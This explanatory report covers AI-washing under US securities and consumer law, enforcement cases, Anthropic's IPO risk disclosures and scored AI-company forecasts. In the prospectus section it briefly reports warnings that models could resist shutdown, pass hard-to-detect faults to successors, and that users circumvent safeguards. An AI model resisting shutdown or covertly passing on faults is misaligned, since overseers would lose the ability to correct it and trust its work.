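False or misleading claims about a company's use of AI, or about what its AI can do, are usually called AI-washing. Investors who lose money because a company lied about its technology can sue, and regulators and prosecutors can also act. In the United States, they have had the most success against companies that falsely described a particular product. Claims about how fast AI is improving are much harder to challenge.

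### What an investor has to prove

The main American rule against deceiving investors is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, adopted in 1942. It covers trades in shares of private companies as well as listed ones. An investor who sues under it must prove that a statement was material and false or misleading, that the speaker intended to deceive, that the investor relied on the statement, and that it caused the investor a loss.

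Under the Supreme Court's test, as described in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and its size. A 20% chance that a start-up's only model will fail is probably material, while the same chance of failure for one of a large company's hundred products probably isn't.

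Intent, which includes recklessness but not ordinary carelessness, is often the hardest thing to prove. Under a 1995 law, the investor's complaint must contain facts that make fraud at least as likely as an innocent explanation. She normally has to find those facts before she can demand the company's internal documents.

An investor who sues over a false statement usually doesn't have to show that she heard it if she bought her shares on an exchange, because courts presume that the market price reflected it. The Supreme Court accepted this presumption in 1988, in a case against Basic, a company that had falsely denied being in merger talks. The shareholders who sued had sold their shares too cheaply after the denials, so Rule 10b-5 covers understatement as well as overstatement. Buyers of a private company's shares can't use the presumption and have to show what they heard and believed.

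Finally, the lie must have caused the loss. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share that would have cost $80 if the company had been honest. The truth comes out and the price falls to $50, but a general market decline caused $30 of the fall. She can recover the other $20. If she had sold for $100 before anyone learned the truth, she could recover nothing.

The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss when it brings a case, and under some provisions it only has to prove negligence.

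### How courts treat different kinds of claim

Suppose a listed company makes the three claims below.

| Claim | Likely treatment | What could make the company liable |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI is revolutionary" | Puffery | Adding a false detail that people can check, such as how much money it saves customers |
| "Our model will match experts by 2028" | Protected forecast | Giving no real warnings and knowing that the forecast was false |
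| "Our system runs without human help" | Statement of fact | Knowing that people did much of the work |

Puffery is praise too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim. In August 2025, a federal court in California dismissed an investor suit against the software company GitLab, partly because it found some of the statements at issue to be puffery. One was "we feel good about our ability to compete," according to National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025). OpenAI's marketing line about GPT-6 Astra's intelligence and alignment would probably count as puffery too.

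Words such as "we believe" give a company further protection, and Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, think such wording helped GitLab win. But in a 2015 case about a share offering, the Supreme Court held that an opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it, and can mislead if he leaves out facts that undermine its basis. Courts have since applied this reasoning to fraud claims under Rule 10b-5. A chief executive who said "we believe our model is reliable" could therefore mislead investors if his engineers had just told him it wasn't.

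The 1995 law also protects forecasts by companies that already file reports with the SEC. In a private lawsuit, the company wins if it gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Courts disagree about whether such warnings protect a speaker who knew the forecast was false. The protection does not apply to cases brought by the SEC or to a company's first sale of shares to the public.

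In December 2025, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Tesla over its self-driving technology. Elon Musk had repeatedly given dates for full autonomy that the company then missed. Pao and colleagues explain that Tesla had warned investors the technology was highly complex and constantly changing, which made it harder to infer fraud from the missed dates. A developer that missed its 2028 forecast could make the same argument.

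The claim about human help describes the present, so the legal protection for forecasts does not apply. A case over Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business, shows how much the exact wording matters. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), an article by lawyers at Alston & Bird, reports that the court let investors challenge the phrase "the human out of the loop" because people did help operate the cars. The court dismissed their complaint about "fully driverless" because the companies had explained that the phrase meant only that the cars had no safety driver inside, and had disclosed that they used remote operators.

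A company that says nothing about its human workers does not break Rule 10b-5, unless another rule requires it to disclose them. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. For example, a developer can keep quiet about a failed training run. But if it tells investors that larger runs have kept producing better models without mentioning the failed one, it may be telling a half-truth.

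### Government cases

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Its chair at the time, Gary Gensler, said the firms had told clients they were using AI in certain ways "when, in fact, they were not" (Carrier Management, 2024). *It's called 'AI washing.'* (Daniel, 2024) points out that the $400,000 they paid in total was not a large settlement for the SEC, but that Gensler mainly wanted to send other companies a message.

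The table lists these and later cases. Most of the details come from *The First Real Test*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Those on Presto Automation, which sold technology to restaurants, come from the SEC's order against it.

| Company | Claim | What the government found or alleges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | It had not built the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
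| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false or misleading | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient (2024) | Its AI stopped about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products | It had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related accounting case; a year and a day in prison |
| Presto Automation (2025) | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help, and an early version used another company's technology | Order to stop; no fine |
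| Nate (2025) | Its AI completed online purchases "without human intervention" | Its automation rate was "effectively zero" | Founder pleaded not guilty |

Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million for Nate, the shopping app company he founded. He allegedly told an investor that the app succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app* (Morris, 2025) reports the accusation that workers in the Philippines and Romania were placing the orders. According to the SEC and prosecutors, Saniger hid this by restricting access to the company's automation figures and having staff handle investors' orders first, so that the app seemed to work smoothly.

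The SEC sued Saniger in April 2025, and the Justice Department announced criminal charges at the same time. He pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). His lawyers had until September 2026 to file pretrial motions, and the court scheduled a conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel considers this the first case of its kind to head towards trial. Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested the agency's arguments. At trial, a jury could convict Saniger for lying about the call centres without deciding how much a company may exaggerate what a working model can do.

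In April 2026, prosecutors charged the chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, which said it used AI to automate business tasks, with defrauding investors and banks by misstating the company's finances. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates, notes that the company had lost 99% of its peak value of $2.4 billion before it went bankrupt. As with Kubient, AI made the business attractive, but much of the case concerned ordinary accounting.

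The SEC under President Trump has not given up cases over false claims about AI. Its enforcement director described a "back to basics" approach in May 2026, focused on fraud in share offerings, accounts and company disclosures. The agency created a unit in 2025 whose work includes fraud involving AI. Its examiners planned to check claims about AI in 2026, but they examine firms such as investment advisers and brokers, not developers of AI models. Velikodny expects the SEC to pursue outright deception and be less aggressive about ambiguous or aspirational claims. Most of what AI executives say about future progress is ambiguous or aspirational.

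### False claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act without showing that anyone bought shares or that the company meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply.

One of five FTC cases was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Three other cases were against businesses that allegedly promised people income from online shops run with the help of AI. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC settled that case but withdrew the order in December 2025, under new leadership.

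A later FTC case is closer to the disputes over benchmark scores. Workado claimed its software could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said in 2025 that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text, about the same as guessing if half the texts were written by AI. The exact figure made the claim easy to disprove. A frontier developer that advertised its model as "expert-level" in law would face similar questions about its evidence, although it would probably have many more test results.

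### Private lawsuits

CRA counted 87 class actions from 2021 to the first quarter of 2026 in which investors said a listed company had made false or misleading statements about AI. The yearly number fell from 14 in 2021 to 9 in 2023, then rose to 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025.

Cornerstone Research, another consultancy, counted only 15 cases in 2024 and 16 in 2025. CRA searched complaints for terms such as "machine learning" and included any case with at least one accusation about AI, even if most of the complaint was about something else. A narrower definition would give a lower count. The two consultancies agree that the number more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, but disagree on whether it rose or fell slightly in 2025.

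Only 37 of CRA's cases involved a claim that a company had exaggerated what its AI could do. In 67 cases, investors said the company had misled them about demand for its AI products, their sales or their effect on its business. A case can belong to both groups. In 2026, for example, investors sued Oracle for allegedly understating the cost of building AI infrastructure. Private suits are therefore more often about a company's finances, while most government cases concern AI that did not exist or did not work as described.

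Many of these suits fail early. Lawyers at Alston & Bird looked at the first nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI cases filed from January 2023 to June 2025. The companies won all nine at least in part, though some accusations survived. Contrary to some predictions, the lawyers found that AI cases were no more likely to survive than the average investor suit.

Whether a court lets an accusation proceed often depends on evidence from insiders. GigaCloud, an online marketplace, said it used "complex AI software", but investors said it actually relied on manual calculations and 100 IT employees. The court let this accusation proceed largely because employees supported it, Law360 reports. In the GitLab case, former employees also criticised the company's AI, but the complaint did not name any feature that fell short.

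Class actions are a poor guide to how common exaggeration is, because lawyers usually sue after a share price falls. In CRA's cases, the typical company had lost 58% of its peak market value by the end of the period covered by the suit. A company that exaggerates while its shares keep rising is much less likely to be sued.

### The Delaware ruling on an app that did not work

In April 2026 a Delaware judge ruled against two founders who had described a planned product as if it existed. The ruling matters beyond Delaware because many American companies are incorporated there.

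Kevin Kulak lent $250,000 to Movado PT Technologies, a start-up developing an app to analyse people's movements and suggest exercises. Its June 2020 presentation to investors described a "fully autonomous exercise coach" that watched users and tracked their posture. One founder, Keren-Or On, later admitted under questioning that there had been no working product and that the platform was only a "vision". Her brother Itshak said he was "not a technical person".

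In *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al* (McCormick, 2026), Kulak won his fraud claim without a trial. Keren-Or On and her brother argued that Kulak was complaining about speculation and forward-looking statements. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick answered that the presentation used the present tense and did not say the technology was unfinished. She found that Keren-Or On had known the claims were false and that her brother had at least been reckless, because anyone raising money should first find out whether the product works.

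Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) took the ruling as a sign that Delaware courts won't always excuse AI-washing as "mere puffery". That is a reasonable inference, but McCormick did not discuss puffery by name. She rejected the defence that the claims were forecasts. The founders also represented themselves, and one had admitted the central facts, so a company with good lawyers and a partly working product would be much harder to beat. A Delaware decision a month earlier did consider puffery directly, but it concerned promises made during a merger, as Weinstein, Richter and Epstein explain in *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery*.

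### Apple's promises about Siri

The suit over Apple's voice assistant, Siri, is a harder test because Apple had a real product and was promising to improve it. In June 2024 the company announced AI features that would let Siri use personal information and control apps. The first investor complaint, published by the law firm BLB&G (2025), quotes Apple's promises that the features would arrive "over the next year" or "in the coming months". Apple delayed some of the features in March 2025.

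South Korea's National Pension Service leads the investors suing Apple, whose losses could come to hundreds of billions of dollars. They accuse Apple of misleading them about both Siri and its compliance with a court order on app sales, so the Siri claims account for only part of that sum. According to CNA's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*, Apple says there is no proof that it knew in June 2024 that the Siri features would take longer than expected.

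If the court treats the dates as forecasts, the case may depend on Apple's warnings and on what its managers knew. Investors would have a stronger claim if they could show that Apple presented unfinished features as already working. On 25 February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. Kessler Topaz, a law firm on the investors' side, reported in August that both sides had finished their written arguments, and the court does not seem to have ruled by then.

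Customers have sued Apple separately, saying they would not have bought an iPhone 16, or would have paid less for it, if they had known the Siri advertisements were false. In September 2025 Apple asked the court to dismiss that case too, arguing that a delay to two features could not support such broad accusations (MacRumors, *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features*, 2025).

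### Why claims about general progress are hard to challenge

None of these cases concerns a statement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google about how fast AI in general is progressing. Sam Altman's November 2024 post "there is no wall" is an example of such a statement that an investor would find hard to challenge in court.

She would first have to say what "wall" meant. If it meant that pretraining gains were shrinking, she would have some evidence from the press reports about Orion. If it meant that AI had stopped improving, the post was true. Altman could also call the post an opinion, and she would then need evidence that he did not hold that opinion.

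Because OpenAI was a private company, she could not rely on the presumption about market prices and would have to show that the post influenced her, although investors in a private company usually see its accounts and may have questioned its managers. She would also have no loss to recover, even if the post had been a lie, because investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion two years later, and anyone who had bought shares at the time of the post would have made a large profit.

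Pao and colleagues also warn that precise language can be riskier than vague language. In the Cruise case, the court dismissed the complaint about "fully driverless". But it would not dismiss the complaint about the more technical term "Level 4 autonomy" on the ground that the claim was true, because it could not yet judge whether the cars met the engineering definition. Pao and colleagues expect companies to respond with less precise descriptions. A frontier developer would then make fewer statements like "our model solves 40% of these tasks" and more like "our model is a major step forward", so outsiders could check less of what it says.

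Investors can sometimes challenge a company's claims about its own progress. Nineteen of CRA's cases concern AI research or investment, a category that includes misleading statements about the progress of a company's AI projects. The SEC has also challenged a promise about future technology, in a case against Destiny Robotics that Velikodny describes. The company said it was developing a sophisticated humanoid robot on a timetable that the SEC considered unrealistic. But the SEC also accused it of misusing investors' money, so the case does not show that an overoptimistic forecast alone would be enough for a case.

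*AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) objected that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise huge sums while disclosing less than listed companies do. It called for the SEC to apply public companies' standards to both companies and to specify which AI failures a company must report. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so investors who buy them on the exchange can use the presumption about market prices. If its executives said that a training run had met its targets when internal reports recorded that it had failed, investors would have a specific statement to challenge and could use the share price to measure their loss. Shareholders could also sue if the company falsely played down its progress and they sold too cheaply as a result.

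European law is stricter about when a company can stay silent. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, a listed company must normally publish inside information as soon as possible if it would affect the share price. If a listed developer's most important training run failed, it might have to tell investors, whereas Rule 10b-5 would let it stay silent. The developer could delay the announcement to protect its legitimate interests, but only if the information stayed secret and did not conflict with its latest public statement on the same subject. Since June 2026, companies have also been exempt from announcing intermediate steps in a long process, and a developer might argue that a single training run is such a step.

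A company can also break the regulation through carelessness, by spreading information about its shares that it should have known was false or misleading, even if an investor suing under American law could not prove intent. But the duty to publish inside information applies only to companies that have sought or approved trading of their shares in the EU, so it does not bind a developer listed only in New York.

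## What companies say in a stock-market prospectus

An investor who sues over a chief executive's remark on a podcast generally has to prove that the executive was at least reckless about the truth. If the company makes the same claim in its prospectus, people who buy shares in the offering can sue it without proving recklessness, even if everyone involved was sincere.

### Stricter liability and less promotion

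Before selling shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement with the SEC, and the prospectus is the main part of that statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake.

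A company's directors and the banks that sell its shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly and reasonably believed the statements in the prospectus. Anthropic used 22 banks, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. All of them had a financial reason to ask for evidence behind the company's claims about Claude.

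Section 11 measures a buyer's loss from the offer price, which for Anthropic was $83. Trading opened at $111.50, but someone who paid that and later sold at $90 could recover nothing under Section 11, because $90 is above the offer price. If the price dropped to $60, the loss would be $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for the 980 million shares in the offering. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that something other than a misleading statement in the prospectus caused part of the fall.

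In a 2023 case against the software company Slack, the Supreme Court held that people who buy on the exchange must also trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. A buyer may therefore be unable to prove that her share came from the offering rather than from an employee.

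The 1933 act also limits promotion. Until a company has publicly filed its registration statement, it may not offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in them as an illegal offer. The company may still publish a short factual notice. Anthropic (2026) published one on 1 June, saying that it had submitted a confidential draft and had not yet set a price or the number of shares. In October it cited these rules in declining to answer a columnist's questions about its filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

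Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's share sale in 2004. Google got around the problem by adding the interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for the accuracy of what the founders had told the magazine.

A company can still promote its technology under these rules. It may keep publishing ordinary news for customers, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 while its offering was pending. It can also pitch investors in a roadshow, a series of meetings and videos. According to Inquisitr, Dario Amodei said in Anthropic's roadshow video that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if the company did things right. Section 11 does not cover the video, but another part of the act lets buyers sue over misleading sales material unless the seller shows it took reasonable care.

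Finally, the 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so an executive who predicts when AI will match human experts has a good reason to leave the date out of the prospectus. Under an older doctrine, courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings.

### Why companies list so many risks

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the main factors that make the shares a risky investment. Companies usually list many more, because adding a warning costs much less than leaving one out. If $22.5 billion were at stake in a lawsuit, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing over a missing paragraph would be an expected loss of $2.25 million. A lawyer can write the paragraph for a tiny fraction of that, and it will hardly put off investors who expect a long list anyway. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at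 the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such lists are common.

A listed risk is weak evidence of what managers expect, because they would include it whether they thought the chance was 1% or 30%. The length of the list does give some information about a company's risk. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risk wrote more about it. But that was a pattern across many companies' annual reports, and it doesn't show how likely any one risk is.

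Readers can learn more from the tense of the verbs, because an appeals court held in 2023, in a case against Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. Anthropic wrote, in effect, that people "have been" getting around its safeguards and might do so again. It also wrote that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. These admissions commit the company to much more than a warning that models "could" resist being shut down.

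### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026. CBS News counted 335 pages, 93 of them about risks. The risk section makes up about 30% of the filing's 240,000 words, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

Anthropic made sweeping claims about AI even in a prospectus, where securities law applies. The company told investors that AI would change every part of the economy more than "industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet" had, and that well-managed AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach. These claims are about as optimistic as Amodei's "age of miracles". Anthropic put "we believe" before the comparison with electricity, so an investor challenging it would have to dispute an opinion about the distant future.

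On other subjects, the filing differs more from what Anthropic has said elsewhere. The passages in the table come from four news articles. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the warning about extinction, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the warning about training runs. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* has the passage on safety measures. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates a passage on AI research that Anthropic added on 2 November.

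| Subject | In the filing | Elsewhere | How the filing compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | People inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns that AI without proper safeguards could pose "existential risks to humanity" | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | Weaker |
| AI-driven research | Anthropic may soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI | In September, it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI | Stronger |
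| Progress slowing down | "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" | In November 2024, Amodei would bet on scaling continuing but was "not certain of that" | About the same, but less specific |
| Slowing down on purpose | Safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors | Amodei promised on 19 November to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release | Weaker |

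The passage on AI-driven research is the most revealing. In the October version, Anthropic already told investors that Claude was doing a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a model could pass hard-to-detect faults on to its successors. In the passage added on 2 November, it also admitted that it had once failed to notice in time that its research had accelerated sharply. It said that no existing model had crossed its threshold, but that it was still assessing the data.

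Section 11 may have encouraged this candour, because courts judge a registration statement by whether it was accurate on the day it took effect, which for Anthropic was just before trading began. A company that expected to cross its own safety threshold soon would have taken a serious legal risk by not saying so. But Anthropic also had new estimates and new models, so the law may not have been the deciding factor. The filing goes further than the company's September safety document, but not much further than its June post, which warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement (Fortune, 2026).

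凤凰网 notes that sceptics may see the passage as advertising, since a prospectus is also a sales document and investors might like the idea of a model that improves itself. That suspicion is reasonable because "may soon" is hard to prove false. The statement that no existing model had crossed the threshold is more specific, and buyers could sue over it if internal records showed that Anthropic had concluded otherwise. That legal risk makes the statement more credible than the same claim in an interview.

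The warning that a training run might fail is close to boilerplate, since any AI developer could print it. It is slight evidence that Anthropic's most important run had not just failed, because if it had, describing failure as only a possibility might have misled buyers in the way the Facebook ruling describes.

Anthropic also disclosed that more than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If it stopped improving its models while competitors kept improving theirs, it could start losing customers within months. It acknowledged that the differences between the leading developers' models may shrink, which would make it harder to charge high prices.

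Anthropic's computing contracts are better evidence of what its managers expect than the warning about training runs, because the contracts commit the company to spending money. Its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion on 30 September, according to the amended filing.

Anthropic made its promise to take "as long as is necessary" the day after it set its offer price, so nobody who bought in the offering could have relied on it. In a September draft, it had told investors something rather different, describing a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). An investor would take that to mean frequent new models. The two statements conflict only if safety ever requires a long delay, and Anthropic did not tell investors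 what it would do in that case.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Many journalists were struck by how alarming the filing was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called it "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company preparing to go public. Wang and Soni wrote that few companies, if any, had ever suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

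Zvi Mowshowitz read the same document and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats making AI share human aims as a fairly ordinary problem. The sentence on existential risk supports his complaint about wording, because in it Anthropic reports that people, including some of its own staff, have raised concerns, but does not say whether the company shares them.

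The journalists compared Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, few of which mention extinction. Mowshowitz compared the filing with what Anthropic's leaders say in public. Both comparisons are fair, but his is more useful for judging whether Anthropic understates what it believes. The difference between "concerns have been raised" in the filing and the chief executive's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of destruction supports him, although that personal estimate isn't necessarily the company's official view.

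The softer wording also has a legal explanation. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reports. A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran. Investor-protection law gives Anthropic a reason to mention the danger, but the threat of such lawsuits gives it a reason not to sound convinced, so it can meet both needs by referring to concerns that people have raised.

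A prospectus is a poor place to look for a company's view of extinction. It is meant to tell investors how they could lose money, and they would lose their whole investment in either a bankruptcy or human extinction. Chakravorti objects more generally that Anthropic lists harms only where they could cost the company money. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and no mention of workers losing their skills.

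Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic presents "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as its core business plan, and tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This reading fits the company's dependence on new models. But in the passage added on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, and that it was considering changing its safety policy to guarantee this. The plan is therefore for AI to do much more of the research while people stay in control of it.

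Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing costly decisions, including strict filters on biology questions, the delayed release of Claude Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. A critic who doubts Anthropic's principles would find this list reassuring, but an investor might see lost sales. Anthropic therefore has a reason to stress its sacrifices to critics and to describe them to investors as a competitive risk.

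Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times took a view between these extremes. He called Anthropic's filing "an extraordinary document" but also typical of its kind, since most companies about to go public mix ambition with disclaimers. Anthropic used the phrase "Company Purpose", which refers to benefiting humanity, 42 times, and told investors it could not assure them that it would achieve this purpose.

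### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX's prospectus covers its AI business, xAI, along with its rockets and satellites. Wang and Soni counted about 38 pages of risks in a main body of 277 pages, or 14%. Anthropic's September draft had about 80 pages of risks out of 261, or 31%.

This does not mean SpaceX's managers are half as worried about AI. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said in 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI ending humanity, which is close to Amodei's estimate. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and earns nearly all its revenue from AI, while SpaceX had other businesses to describe. The companies also wrote in different styles. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* compares SpaceX's prospectus to frenzied science fiction and describes Anthropic's as moving between reverence and "omens of doom".

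SpaceX raised $75 billion when it sold its shares in June 2026, and the total rose to $85.7 billion once its banks used their option to buy more. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, which would rise to $93.5 billion if its banks did the same. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's co-founders and largest shareholders generally have to wait up to a year before selling more shares, so they would gain little from a few weeks of unjustified excitement.

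OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June but has not published a prospectus. Yeni Şafak reports that it plans to wait until 2027 and see how investors respond to Anthropic. The SEC requires a company that submits drafts confidentially to publish its filing and earlier drafts at least 15 days before a roadshow. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and set a price range 15 days later. Outsiders can therefore expect at least two weeks to study OpenAI's prospectus before its roadshow, and they will be able to compare the drafts to see how its description of its progress changed.

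The SEC also publishes its correspondence with companies about their filings, but no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December at the earliest. The letters could show whether SEC staff asked Anthropic for evidence behind any of its claims about AI, and how it responded.

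## How company forecasts have compared with results

Lawyers discourage putting promises with deadlines in a prospectus, so most forecasts about AI come from interviews, blog posts and meetings with staff. Enough deadlines have passed to ask whether discounting what insiders said would have made predictions of AI progress more accurate.

### What makes a score fair

A forecast needs a date and an outcome that others can check before anyone can score it, and someone other than the forecaster should judge whether it came true. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic's models might reach the company's next safety level, ASL-3, that year. Two months later Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without establishing that the model needed them. The forecast was right, but Anthropic itself made the decision that fulfilled it.

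A fair assessment of company forecasts counts both the correct and the incorrect ones. Executives make many predictions, and their companies tend to remind the public of those that came true, while critics collect those that didn't.

Amodei made the ASL-3 remark at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He also said, with 70% or 80% confidence, that within two to four years AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. Few executives give probabilities, which make forecasts much easier to score, although this forecast could remain unresolved until March 2029.

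Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that executives give a 90% chance to events that happen only 60% of the time. Their score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33.

A listener who discounts their 90% forecast to 60% scores 0.24, but if she discounts it to 20%, she scores 0.40, which is worse than believing the original forecast. In this example, discounting improves her accuracy only if her estimate stays above 30%.

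### Nine forecasts

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Missed | No agreed test |
| OpenAI, December 2022 | Revenue of $1 billion in 2024 (investor pitch, reported by Reuters) | End of 2024 | **Too low**: about $3.7 billion | OpenAI's accounts, through the press |
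| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human", "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed | No agreed test |
| Amodei, November 2024 | Models will "probably be at 90%" on SWE-bench in another year | November 2025 | Slightly too high: about 81% | Anthropic |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Mixed: programmers used agents heavily, but most executives surveyed saw little effect from AI | Outside researchers |
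| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, "essentially all" in twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 | Too early: over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Came true in mathematics | Outside experts and proof-checking software |
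| Anthropic, October 2025 | Run rate of $20 billion, or $26 billion at best, in 2026 (internal targets, reported by Reuters) | End of 2026 | **Too low**: $30 billion by April | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure | OpenAI |

These forecasts don't give a reliable success rate because there are few of them and they are famous ones, and people remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. But they show that companies have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic.

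Musk's dates for AGI were the furthest off. A month before his second deadline, the best models scored below 1% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. In January 2026 he gave a new date, the end of that year or 2027 at the latest. He tends to replace an old date before most people check it, so someone who hears only his latest forecast won't notice that earlier ones were wrong.

The two revenue forecasts were far too low. OpenAI made its forecast within weeks of launching ChatGPT, when nobody knew how many people would pay for it. Anthropic passed its best-case forecast about eight months early. Even if OpenAI was right that $8 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion run rate should not count, the remaining $22 billion was already above the main target. Companies have some reason to give investors revenue targets they can beat, because investors punish a miss in the next funding round. They have less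 reason to be careful about a date for AGI, which no contract or accounting rule defines.

Amodei's SWE-bench forecast was closer than it looks. OpenAI's later audit suggested that a model could honestly solve only about 84% of that benchmark.

### The share of code written by AI

Amodei did not say in March 2025 whose code he meant, but if he meant all software, he was wrong about the timing. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers published on GitHub at the end of 2024. In October 2025, a month after Amodei's first deadline, Google's chief executive said AI wrote nearly half of his company's code.

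That same month, Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. The company's later figures make this harder to judge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. According to a note, the "90% or more" cited by the company's leaders included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure covers only code merged into the company's main software, and only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude.

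The two figures are compatible. If Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, people wrote 8 and other software generated 10, Claude's share would be 82% of all the lines but 91% of those written by Claude or a person. Amodei was assessing his own forecast, though, and he chose the more flattering measure.

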